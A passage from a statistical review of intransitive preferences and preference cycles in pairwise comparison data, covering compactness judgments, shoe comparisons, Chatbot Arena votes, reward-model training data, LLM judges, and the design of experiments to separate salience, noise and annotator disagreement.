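Noise could also explain the pairwise inconsistencies. Twenty pairs of districts appear in both the pairwise data and the rankings, and in four of them the majority of pairwise votes goes against the order that most rankers gave. Suppose 60% of people favour the same district under both methods, 55 people judge the pair, and 13 rank it. (Bower and Balzano used the rankings of a group of 13 to choose the settings, and some of the districts that group ranked also appear in the pairs.) The two majorities would then disagree 26% of the time, or in about five of 20 pairs. If 70% of people favoured the same district, the majorities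 would disagree in only about one.

A majority near 60% is plausible for these judgments. In their study of 40 workers, Kaufman and colleagues found an agreement rate of 54%, which is the rate we would expect if about 64% of people favoured the same district in every pair.

Bower and Balzano also don't report whether their model correctly predicts the four inconsistent pairs or the 17 strong violations. Its higher correlation with the rankings could come entirely from other pairs.

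### The triad that motivated the model

The triad of districts that opens Bower and Balzano's paper is stronger evidence against Bradley-Terry than the overall counts. The choice rates are 100% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 70% for A over C. If these rates are accurate, they violate strong stochastic transitivity and so rule out Bradley-Terry.

The accuracy of these percentages depends on the number of votes. With 55 votes on each pair, the difference between 100% and 70% is far too large to be chance. But a figure of 70% could come from as few as ten votes. If each pair had ten votes, A really had the same chance of beating B and C, and A lost three of the 20 votes, all three losses would fall in the comparison with C about one time in ten. Bower and Balzano also picked this triad as an illustration, so it is probably more extreme than most of the 48.

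Even if we take the percentages at face value, they don't require attention to shift. The three probabilities around the triad are 1.00, 0.67 and 0.30, which sum to 1.97. This is just within the limit of 2 from the triangle inequality, so a mixture of people with different rankings can produce them:

- 67% rank the districts A, B, C.
- 3% rank them A, C, B.
- 30% rank them C, A, B.

Everyone in this population ranks A above B, but most consider C the least compact of the three and nearly a third consider it the most compact. This could happen if C does well on a feature that only some people care about. The sum is so close to 2 that the true value could easily be on the other side, given sampling error, so the triad can't rule out a mixture or confirm one.

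Bower and Balzano's explanation fits the numbers less neatly than it first appears to. They say that when people compare A with B or C, one of the most salient features is how far the shape is from convex (a convex shape has no inlets or arms). They say this feature no longer stands out between B and C, and people have to consider everything.

Suppose convexity alone decided both of A's comparisons, and A's true chance against B was 98%, since a probability of exactly 100% would need an infinite gap. A's log odds would be 3.9 against B and 0.85 against C, so its lead in convexity over B would be 4.6 times its lead over C. The difference in convexity between B and C would then be 3.6 times the difference between A and C. Convexity should therefore stand out even more between B and C than between A and C, and it would favour C, but 67% of people chose B. Convexity alone therefore can't account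 for A's comparisons, though the salient-feature model can still fit the triad if a second feature also affects them.

### Shoes

Bower and Balzano's other real data set, UT Zappos50K, contains comparisons of shoes. People saw two images and chose the shoe that was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. Each attribute has about 2,700 to 2,900 distinct pairs, and five people judged each pair. Some comparisons were coarse, such as a slipper against a high heel, and others were fine-grained, such as two slippers.

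These data contain no rankings, so Bower and Balzano tested how often each model predicted the majority's choice in pairs it was not trained on. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

| Comparison | Salient-feature | All-feature | Ranking SVM | RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, coarse | 73% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| Pointy, coarse | 78% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| Sporty, coarse | 78% | 80% | 79% | 78% |
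| Comfort, coarse | 77% | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Open, fine | 60% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Pointy, fine | 59% | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| Sporty, fine | 59% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Comfort, fine | 56% | 58% | 58% | 59% |

The salient-feature and all-feature models perform about equally well. The salient-feature model does better on one row, worse on four and the same on three, and none of the differences is larger than the usual variation between splits.

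The paper gives the number of features for each shoe as 960 in some places and 990 in others. The models must have used 990, because in one split the best version of the salient-feature model selected 980 features for each pair.

Bower and Balzano argue that the tie still supports their model, since the best versions did not use every feature. But those versions used an average of 550 to 663 features, depending on the attribute, and for comfort the best number ranged from 40 to 950 across the ten splits. If people compared shoes on a few features that stood out, we would expect a smaller and more stable number. However, these features are numbers that software extracted from the images, and a person who notices one thing about a shoe may be responding to hundreds of them.

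The shoe data also can't show whether people choose in cycles, because they contain no complete triads, and about 93% of the shoes appear in only one pair for a given attribute. The questions made shifts of attention less likely by telling people which feature to compare, such as how pointy the shoes were. People choosing the better of two chatbot answers have to decide for themselves what matters.

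### A second test of the salient-feature model

De Peuter and colleagues are the only other group known to have refit the salient-feature model to human choices. They compared it with their own model, CRCS, which assumes that people combine noisy estimates of total utility with feature-by-feature comparisons. They also tested Bradley-Terry with features, the linear context logit (in which the average features of the options change the weights) and a combination of CRCS with the context logit. The table shows the average loss on held-out choices (lower is better). Only the district data consist of choices between two options.

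| Data | Options per choice | Guessing | Bradley-Terry | Salient-feature | Context logit | CRCS | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | 2 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.614 | 0.627 | 0.610 |
| Hotels | 3 | 1.099 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Rental properties | 3 | 1.099 | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| Cars | 6 | 1.792 | 1.593 | 1.593 | 1.563 | 1.573 | 1.591 |

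The salient-feature model does better than Bradley-Terry on only one of the four datasets, districts, and only by 0.001. The hotel and rental property data aren't a demanding test of salience, because each option has only two features and the model can only use one or both.

The district result matters more, because the votes appear to be the same ones that Bower and Balzano used. The total and average losses imply about 5,380 comparisons, and Bower and Balzano had 5,376 before they dropped the rarely judged pairs. The main difference is that De Peuter and colleagues used six measures of shape instead of 27. With this shorter list, the salient-feature model predicts votes no better than Bradley-Terry, as we would expect if its earlier advantage came from cutting down a long list of overlapping features. However, Bower and Balzano reported agreement with rankings, while this table shows predictions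 of votes.

The context logit predicts the district votes clearly better than Bradley-Terry, but this doesn't show that the comparison itself changes people's weights. For six features, the context logit has 36 extra parameters. Of these, 21 add squares and products of features to each district's own score, and only the other 15 can make choices inconsistent. The Bradley-Terry model in the test had no squares or products, so a version with a nonlinear score for each district might have predicted the votes just as well. De Peuter and colleagues also don't say whether they kept all the votes on a pair together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, a flexible model could predict better by learning the results of particular pairs.

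They then tested how well the weights learned from the district votes reproduced six sets of rankings from the same study. The Kendall correlations were 0.16 for Bradley-Terry, 0.22 for the salient-feature model, 0.29 for the context logit, 0.62 for CRCS and 0.53 for the combination. The salient-feature model again did better than Bradley-Terry, but by much less than in Bower and Balzano's test.

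CRCS looks far better than the other models, but its score depends heavily on assumptions that De Peuter and colleagues added for this test. Without them, its correlation was −0.17, worse than a random ranking. The context logit's correlation was −0.36 without a penalty on its context effects. De Peuter and colleagues tuned these assumptions and penalties on one of the six sets of rankings, which they also included in the final average. They did not adjust Bradley-Terry or the salient-feature model in this way. They suspect that the unadjusted models did badly because participants had different ideas of compactness.

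A much simpler method may work better than any of these models. In their *Supplementary Appendix* (2020), Kaufman, King and Komisarchik average what appear to be the same six measures with equal weights. Across 17,896 districts, the average has a correlation of 0.95 with their own measure of compactness, which they built from people's rankings. This is an ordinary correlation, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.8 for normally distributed scores. The average has an advantage because they selected the six measures for predicting compactness well. Still, it uses no pairwise votes, while Bradley-Terry learned its weights from more than 5,000 votes and reached only 0.16. Either the votes were too noisy to improve on equal weights or people judged the pairs by a different standard from the one they used for ranking.

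### Context effects with more than two options

The rental data provide the best evidence in De Peuter and colleagues' study that context affects individuals. Each participant answered between 530 and 1,060 questions, and the models were fitted to one person at a time, so disagreement between people cannot explain why the context models did better. CRCS and the combination also needed few answers to do better. In a simulation with 75 of the participants, both predicted a person's remaining choices better than the other models after each of 25 selected questions.

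But these participants always saw three properties, and the researchers who collected the data designed the sets so that a third option would affect the choice between the other two. A third option can have this effect even if the person's choices between pairs never form a cycle. The same limit applies to the hotel and car data.

Larger data sets from everyday life raise a different problem, which is that the options people see may depend on what they already want. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, which introduced the context logit, reports that people picked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had higher star ratings, and that people offered oilier sushi were more averse to oiliness. It describes these patterns as correlations, not proof of cause and effect. Travellers who see mostly five-star hotels may have searched for them because they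 have more money, in which case seeing those hotels didn't change their preferences. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the options at random.

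## Cycles and inconsistencies in feedback on language models

Legislative districts and shoes are very different from the text that reward models score. To choose between the explanations, reward model developers would need to know how often people choose in cycles when they compare responses to the same prompt. Public data provide little evidence about this because annotators usually see only two responses to each prompt.

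### Few data sets contain complete triads

A triad needs at least three responses to one prompt and a judgment of every pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern data set, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Each prompt has two responses from different language models, so there are no triads. Three to five people judged each pair, but Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it discards much of the evidence about noise and disagreement.

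Some collections have more comparisons per prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines existing data sets into 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. But at least 95% of the comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, where nobody compared two answers directly. The compilers of the source data sets counted answer A as preferred to answer B if A was posted later but had a higher vote score. Labels made this way cannot form a cycle, because they follow the order of the vote scores.

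The human judgments in MT-Bench are more promising. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark has 80 questions, each with responses from the same six language models. That makes 1,200 pairs and 1,600 triads. But there are only 1,689 human judgments of first-turn responses, or about 1.4 per pair. With so few judgments, noise alone would produce some cycles, so a simple count of them would mean little. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of cycles in human judgments of responses to the same prompt.

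### A cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see responses from two language models and vote for one. Nearly every pair of responses is new, but the same pairs of models recur. Xing used these repeated comparisons to test whether one score per model fits the votes.

The data contain 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped the 31% that ended in a tie, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest group of models that these pairs connect. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

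For each pair of models, Xing calculated the log odds of one beating the other, adding half a win to each side to keep the value finite when one model won every vote. Xing then used least squares, weighting each pair by its number of votes, to find the model scores whose differences best matched these log odds. Bradley-Terry can represent the score differences, and the remainder is the cyclic part of the data.

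In a least-squares fit, the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole:

Σ n·L² = Σ n·(score part)² + Σ n·(cyclic part)²,

where L is the log odds for a pair and n is its number of votes. The cyclic share is the last term divided by the total. For Jim's adviser, who chose in a cycle with three equal majorities, it is 100%. For the invented triad with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, which contains no preference cycle, it is 18%.

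The cyclic share of the Arena votes is 4.2%. Noise alone would produce some of this. There are 74 log odds but only 31 independent score differences, so noise can move the log odds away from any set of scores in 43 independent directions. To estimate how much noise would contribute, Xing simulated 2,000 data sets from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, with the same number of votes on each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and 0.8% of them had a share at least as large as the real one (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result (p = 0.007). One score per model, plus noise, therefore does not fully explain these votes.

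But the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits remain after a rough correction for noise. When a choice is close to even, an error of d in the log odds adds about d²/8 to the loss, in natural-log units. So a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of about 0.085 in the log odds, or two percentage points in the probability of winning. An error of that size can reverse a majority only between models that are almost tied.

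It is also too small to detect in any one triad. The average pair has 203 votes, which gives its log odds a standard error of about 0.14. Even if all three pairs in a triad were off by 0.085 in the same direction, the cycle sum would be only about one standard error from zero. Each pair would need more than 1,500 votes for the sum to be three standard errors from zero. The most extreme triad in the data is about that far from zero, which Xing calls unremarkable given how many triads there are. The evidence comes from the total, so it doesn't show which models are responsible.

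### Why a cycle among models is not a cycle among responses

This analysis compares models, and each model produces a different response to every prompt. Suppose that everyone ranks three models ABC for coding, BCA for writing and CAB for mathematics. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, the pooled votes form the same cycle as in Condorcet's paradox, although the responses to each prompt have a clear order. Cycles among responses can also cancel out when we pool the prompts.

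Pooling can create a cyclic part even if the order of the models never reverses between prompts or voters. Suppose that half of the prompts are so easy that all three models do equally well and people choose at random. On the other half, people follow Bradley-Terry, with scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. When the two halves are pooled, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% and A beats C 74%. Bradley-Terry would require A to beat C 83% of the time. The cyclic share is 4.3%, without any sampling noise. The observed Arena share is 4.2%, and noise alone would produce more than half of that, so a mixture of easy and hard prompts could easily account for the rest.

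The result also depends on how we count ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant at all when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties are mostly uninformative votes that dilute the pattern. With ties left out, the excess remained significant when Xing lowered the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or raised it to 200 (p = 0.008). The analysis does not account for how the platform chose which models to pair.

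Xing presents the excess as consistent with limited attention, but acknowledges that pooling could also produce it. No result of this test seems able to count against Xing's model, because the model lets attention and a default tendency vary from pair to pair. Xing proves that, without further restrictions, suitable defaults can reproduce any set of log odds from any set of rewards.

### Treating cycles as noise

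Many developers regard cycles as errors to remove. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, made an early case for this by showing that removing cycles improves results. They had language models judge pairs from ten candidate responses to each question, and represented the judgments as a graph with an arrow from each winner to the loser. Their method eliminates cycles by removing arrows with as little total weight as it can find. It then ranks each response by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of wins.

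Removing the cycles raised the average score of the selected responses on five benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points when one language model was the judge. With three small models as judges, the average rose from 54.9% to 56.1%.

Most of these benchmarks test programming, mathematics or questions with a definite answer. Correct answers are better than incorrect ones, so a cycle that includes both must contain a mistake, and removing cycles should help. The gains on the open-ended AlpacaEval benchmark, between 0.1 and 2.2 points with a single judge, are more relevant to preferences. But the task was still to pick one response, which requires some way to break cycles. Dropping the weakest judgments first may work well whether or not the cycles are errors.

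Hu and colleagues also prove that, with enough judges, their method recovers the true order with high probability. The proof assumes that a true order exists and that each judge independently gets every pair in it right more than half the time. Salience would break the second assumption. In the worked cycle from top-1 selection, C beats A 86% of the time, although A has the higher full-feature utility. Adding judges who make the same comparison would make the wrong ranking, C above A, more certain.

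In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how they handled conflicting labels on a large scale when training Skywork AI's family of reward models. They say that human preferences are often intransitive, but they give no count of cycles. They still trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and tried to stop conflicting labels from dominating it.

The developers started with 40 million public preference pairs. In the first stage, people checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled more pairs using the checked ones as examples. The developers then trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong and labelled more pairs like them. They expect cycles and near-ties to be common among these difficult pairs. In the second stage, they trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-checked pairs. One of their filters keeps a pair only if its label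 agrees with the gold model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. They also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back.

This filter removes cycles whatever their cause. If the gold model gives each response one score, the labels that agree with it cannot form a cycle. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that others could use the same curated data to train models that represent cycles, but few cycles would remain in the data for such models to learn.

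The curated data produced better reward models, whereas adding 12 million pairs before curation brought no improvement. The main model, with 8 billion parameters, predicted 77.3% of people's choices in a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models. All these models give each response a single score. A reward model may therefore predict votes badly because its training data is poor, so its errors don't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

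A smaller experiment shows how much the labels depend on what annotators look at. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checks raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had a list of desired qualities, guidelines for the pair, and search engines and language models to check facts, their checks raised it by 3.2 points. The annotators in each condition labelled different data, but before the checks, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by at most 0.6 points. Annotators working without this help seem to have overlooked things that mattered.

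The guidelines could also introduce the problem they are meant to solve. A language model wrote each list of desired qualities after seeing both responses in the pair. If one prompt had three responses, the three pairs could get different lists, and annotators who followed them faithfully could choose in a cycle.

### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Researchers have measured cycles for language models that act as judges, since it is cheap to have a model compare every pair.

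| Study | Judge | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% intransitive |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% intransitive |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% intransitive |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback responses | 10.8% intransitive |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback responses | 7.6% intransitive |
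| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ten solutions to each programming task | 64% of tasks have a cycle |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ten solutions to each mathematics problem | 38% of problems have a cycle |

These figures are not comparable. Ten solutions form 120 triads, so if triads cycled independently, a rate below 1% per triad would produce a cycle in 64% of the tasks. Triads that share a pair are not independent, so the true rate could be higher. Many of the ten solutions were probably equally correct, so the judge would have had to choose between them on trivial grounds. Jahan and colleagues exclude triads in which one response's two wins already rule out a cycle, which raises their rates. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triads, but in at least a third of those that remain after this exclusion.

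The order of presentation can also create cycles. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A. A judge who always picked the first response in each pair would produce a cycle. Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 had the highest rates of cycles, and their accuracy also fell by nearly two percentage points when the researchers swapped the answers, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order to limit this problem.

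Even a clean measurement of this kind would not be evidence about people. Jahan and colleagues ran each judge three times at the setting that minimises randomness and took the majority answer, so the cycles reflect neither disagreement between annotators nor much ordinary noise. The judges also matched the human choice in only 68% to 69% of comparisons, so they could have many cycles that people don't share. For example, if people always preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, a judge that matched them on the first two pairs but reversed the third would always choose in a cycle, yet still agree with people in 67% of comparisons.

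### Ratings that contradict comparisons

An inconsistency can appear between just two responses if people also rate each one separately. Ratings are numbers, so they always put the responses in order, perhaps with ties, but people may prefer the lower-rated response when they compare the two directly.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings of single responses and comparisons between two responses, and asked some annotators to explain their answers. People who compared two responses wrote longer explanations, with more detail about how the responses differed, than people who rated one at a time. The researchers conclude that annotators' preferences vary systematically with the form of the question. This fits Tversky's expectation that presentation affects how people judge options.

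However, different annotators explained the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the conflicts may be ordinary disagreement between people. Such disagreement alone can produce a high conflict rate. Suppose that 75% of people favour response A and 25% favour response B, whichever method is used. If one person rates the two responses and another compares them, their answers will conflict 37.5% of the time, even though the form of the question has no effect. A conflict rate is evidence that the form of the question matters only if it exceeds the rate of disagreement between people who answer the same kind of question.

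Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of the question's form more directly, although their judges were language models. In pairs of MT-Bench responses, they rewrote the one that the judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. In direct comparisons, the judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time. When the judges scored each response separately, the order switched only 9% of the time.

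We would expect this pattern if comparing two responses draws attention to whatever differs between them, including differences in tone that the judge is supposed to ignore. But part of the gap may come from the rating scale. In another test with pairs of equal quality, judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, while they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A scale that produces so many ties can miss a small shift in favour of the rewritten response.

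Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring each response separately for tasks such as following instructions. This also prevents cycles, but only because each response gets a single number. People could still overlook important features when they rate a response by itself.

### What named features predict

Researchers have to construct features before they can apply a feature model to text. Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine qualities: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. Some scores came from simple software and others from language models. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the differences in scores between the two answers in each pair. This is the Bradley-Terry model with features, since the nine weights are the same for every pair.

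The model predicted 68% of the choices in the test set, about as many as the language-model judges. The best judge, GPT-4o, predicted 69%, but a one-point difference is within sampling error for 1,416 test comparisons. Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest positive weights. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05, and relevance had a negative weight (−0.31).

People are unlikely to dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long, overly detailed answers get high relevance scores. Another possibility is that relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness, in which case its weight shows only what relevance adds after the model has accounted for those qualities. The scores also have different ranges, so the weights don't directly show which quality matters most. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, which may reflect who saw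 an answer as well as how good it was.

The fixed weights fail to predict about 32% of choices. Noise, disagreement, missing features and weights that change from pair to pair could all contribute to these errors, but the accuracy figure does not show how much each one contributes.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) learn features from the data using a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each input with a small number of active features. These features capture ways in which the responses in a pair tend to differ. They distinguish between the preferences that a data set can measure and those that annotators express. For example, if the paired responses in a data set never differ in politeness, the choices between them contain no information about whether people value it.

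Data sets vary a great deal in what they can measure. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which describes a toolkit for analysing such data, gives structured formatting a relevance of 0.71 in general Arena data but only 0.20 in PRISM, a data set about value-laden topics. Differences between responses also matter in the salient-feature model, because the top-t rule can select a feature only if the two items differ on it. But people can miss such a difference, so these figures don't estimate how much attention they pay to a feature.

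Preferences also vary between data sets. Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while annotators in the PRISM and HH-RLHF data sets disfavour them. Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. These differences could come from the people, the situations in which they judge, or both, but neither source would make any one person choose in a cycle.

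On the Community Alignment data set, Movva and colleagues learned separate weights for each annotator on the more subjective features. This improved predictions of people's choices, which is evidence against the salient-feature model's assumption that annotators share the same weights, at least for subjective features.

None of these studies uses weights that change with the pair of responses. The general preference model and its hybrid version come closest, since they can represent such changes, but they have no named features. The nine scores from Jahan and colleagues would be enough for a first attempt. A linear context logit would add 81 parameters, only 36 of which could produce a nonzero cycle sum, and the 5,074 scored comparisons might be enough to estimate them. Any improvement from those 36 would have to remain when compared with a model that has separate weights for each annotator,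 but most of these comparisons come from online votes with no record of who preferred which answer.

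## Tests that would separate the explanations

A study designed for the purpose could collect every comparison among three responses to one prompt and record who made each choice. Existing data sets lack this information. The two most important possible results are a preference cycle and a triad whose three probabilities sum to more than 2, which violates the triangle inequality.

### What each model permits

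| Model | Cycle possible? | Sum above 2 possible? | Example | A over B, B over C, C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | No | Scores of 1.79, 0.69 and 0 | 75%, 67%, 14% | 1.56 |
| Mixture of rankings | Yes | No | 40% ABC, 30% BCA, 30% CAB | 70%, 70%, 60% | 2.00 |
| One utility, noise varies by pair | No | Yes | Utilities of 2, 1 and 0; gaps multiplied by 2, 2 and 0.2 | 88%, 88%, 40% | 2.16 |
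| Salient-feature model | Yes | Yes | The worked cycle from top-1 selection | 92%, 88%, 86% | 2.66 |
| General preference model | Yes | Yes | Three vectors of length 2 at equal angles | 97%, 97%, 97% | 2.91 |

The examples prove each "yes" entry. The "no" entries hold because a cycle would violate Bradley-Terry's zero cycle sum, and because the limit of 2 applies to every random-utility model, including Bradley-Terry and mixtures of rankings.

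In the third row, the better item in each pair wins a majority of comparisons, but the sum can exceed 2 when A and C are much harder to compare than the other two pairs. The row allows any pattern of noise, unlike He and Natenzon's moderate utility models, which keep the sum at or below 2.

A triad that cycles and has a sum above 2 therefore rules out the first three models, but it doesn't separate the salient-feature model from the general preference model. All five models can produce a triad with neither violation, so observing one provides little evidence for choosing between them.

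### Why more votes alone are not enough

In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over another equal a default plus attention times the reward gap. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 75% of the vote, so all three log odds are 1.10. With attention set to 1 for every pair, the table shows the defaults that reproduce these votes under two opposite sets of rewards.

| Choice | Log odds | Default if A, B, C have rewards 2, 1, 0 | Default if A, B, C have rewards 0, 1, 2 |
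|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| C over A | 1.10 | 3.10 | −0.90 |

Both versions fit perfectly, although A is the best response in one and the worst in the other. Xing proves that the same construction works for any votes, rewards and attention levels. Without defaults, the rewards must agree with the majorities, but the sizes of the reward gaps are still unknown. For example, log odds of 1 could come from a gap of 1 with attention of 1, or a gap of 10 with attention of 0.1.

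More votes would give a more precise estimate of the log odds but would not show how to divide them among the default, the attention and the reward gap, because each vote depends on these three only through the log odds. A larger reward model has the same problem. A Bayesian prior would select one division, but that choice would come from the prior rather than the votes.

The salient-feature model is similarly flexible if the researcher can choose the selection function after seeing the votes. With the three items from the worked example, we can produce all eight possible sets of majorities (six rankings and two cycles) without changing the weights. With nine features, such as the qualities that Jahan and colleagues scored, there are 511 ways to select at least one feature for a pair, and about 133 million ways for the three pairs in a triad.

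The researcher therefore has to fix the rule before collecting the test votes. This means fixing the list of features, their units, the number of features selected per pair and the way to break ties. The researcher could also use a learned rule, as long as it was learned from other prompts and then frozen.

### Who should judge what

The main sample would judge pairs from complete triads. Each person would see one randomly chosen pair per prompt, so that the same mix of people judges all three pairs and nobody tries to be consistent with an earlier answer. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal whether people default to one position. The study should keep every individual vote, since majority labels from small panels can break the triangle inequality even when every annotator has a consistent ranking.

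A second sample of people would judge all three pairs twice, with other prompts in between. Only this part of the study can show whether one person's preferences cycle. Birnbaum's true-and-error model can separate repeated cycles from mistakes, but it assumes that preferences stay the same between the two rounds. A short gap makes that more likely, but people may then remember the answers from the first round, since a striking answer is easier to remember than a gamble. Using many prompts in a single session would be one compromise.

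A third sample would rank all three responses together. If people simply have different rankings, the share who rank A above B should match the share who choose A over B directly. The salient-feature model predicts reversals for some pairs. Small differences between the shares would not be enough to reject a mixture of rankings, because people may make fewer mistakes when they rank a whole set, which would move the shares away from 50%. But random mistakes cannot turn a majority into a minority, so a reliable reversal would count against a mixture even if the triangle sum is below 2. Detecting a drop from 75% in direct choices to 55% in rankings takes about 85 votes and 85 rankings (a two-sided 5% test with 80% power), and a reversal to 45% takes about 40 of each.

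These participants should give full rankings instead of only naming their favourite. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain why in *RLHF and IIA*, using an example in which 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. In a direct comparison, the first kind wins 60% of the time. If people choose from two nearly identical responses of the first kind and one of the second, the first two get 30% each and the third gets 40%. A standard reward model fitted to these choices gives the third response the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed. In full rankings, 60% of people would still put both responses of the first kind above the third.

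Xu and colleagues reproduced this failure with a real reward model. They used answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and had GPT-4 play annotators who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. When each training query contained one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and one fuller answer from GPT-4, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of test choices. When each query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The three fuller answers split the majority's votes, so each got about 23%, while the concise answer got 30%. A researcher who compared direct choices with first choices from larger sets could mistake this effect for salience.

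### Editing the features

A salient-feature model predicts preferences between new versions of the same responses, while the general preference model can fit a cycle but doesn't predict what would change it. Suppose the three features are the numbers of worked examples, cited sources and safety warnings in an answer, with weights of 1.2, 1 and 0.9. The table gives the predicted shares for A over B, B over C and C over A.

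| Version | A | B | C | Top-1 selection | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 92%, 88%, 86% | 62%, 48%, 40% |
| Weaker features swapped | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 12%, 14%, 8% | 52%, 60%, 38% |
| Warnings made equal | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 92%, 88%, 23–27% | 80%, 69%, 10% |

In the second version, each answer keeps its strongest feature and swaps the values of the other two. For example, A loses a source and gains a warning. Top-1 selection predicts that the cycle will reverse. In the third version, every answer has one warning, so only two features still differ and top-1 selection predicts no cycle. The all-feature model predicts no cycle in any version.

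An experiment would also need to record the direction of each cycle, not only whether one appears. If gaps count in proportion to their square roots, the cycles before and after the swap both run the opposite way from those of top-1 selection.

A mixture of people with different weights can produce the same effects. Suppose three equal groups use every feature, with weights of (1.2, 1, 0.3), (0.3, 1.2, 1) and (1, 0.3, 1.2). They rank the original answers ABC, BCA and CAB, which gives the same cycle as top-1 selection. The swap also reverses this cycle, and equal warnings remove it. Only the strength of the cycle differs, since each majority is two-thirds and the three sum to exactly 2. Successful edits show that the features matter, but to rule out disagreement between people, the researcher still needs a sum above 2, a reversal in the rankings or repeated cycles from the same people.

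Edits to real answers are harder to control than changes to numbers in a table. Adding a source also makes an answer longer and may make it seem more trustworthy, so separate raters should check what each edit changed. The test should also include edits that don't change any model's prediction, to measure how much people react to rewriting in general.

The researcher would then compare the models' predictions on prompts not used for fitting. All versions of a triad, and all the votes on it, must stay on the same side of the data split, or a flexible model could memorise the results for particular responses. The comparison should include a nonlinear model with one score per response, a model with separate weights for each annotator, and a version of the salient-feature model that selects the same number of features at random. These would help show whether better predictions come from squared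 features, disagreement between annotators, or using fewer features at a time.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the best single-score model predicts 50% for every pair and loses 0.19 bits per comparison relative to the true probabilities. If only one triad in a hundred cycles like this, the average loss is 0.0019 bits, about as small as the misfit in the Chatbot Arena votes. The test prompts should therefore include many triads for which at least one model predicts a cycle, along with a random sample to show how common such triads are in practice.

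### How many votes

When each majority around a cycle is 75%, the sum is 2.25, so the study has to detect an excess of 0.25. With n independent votes on each pair, the standard error of the sum is √(3 × 0.75 × 0.25 / n), or 0.75/√n. If the true sum were 2, with each majority at 2/3, the standard error would be 0.816/√n. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the excess, the normal approximation gives

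n = ((1.645 × 0.816 + 0.842 × 0.75) / 0.25)² ≈ 62.

Using 0.75 in both places gives 56 votes per pair, so it is reasonable to plan for about 60 per pair, or 180 for the triad. Showing only that the majorities form a cycle takes about 34 votes per pair, because each 75% majority just has to be distinguishable from 50%.

Testing many triads would produce false alarms, because 5% of triads exactly at the limit would fail the test by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of triads. With 100 triads, each test has a threshold of 0.05%.

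| Majority for each choice | Sum | Votes per pair, one triad | Votes per pair, 100 triads |
|---|---|---|---|
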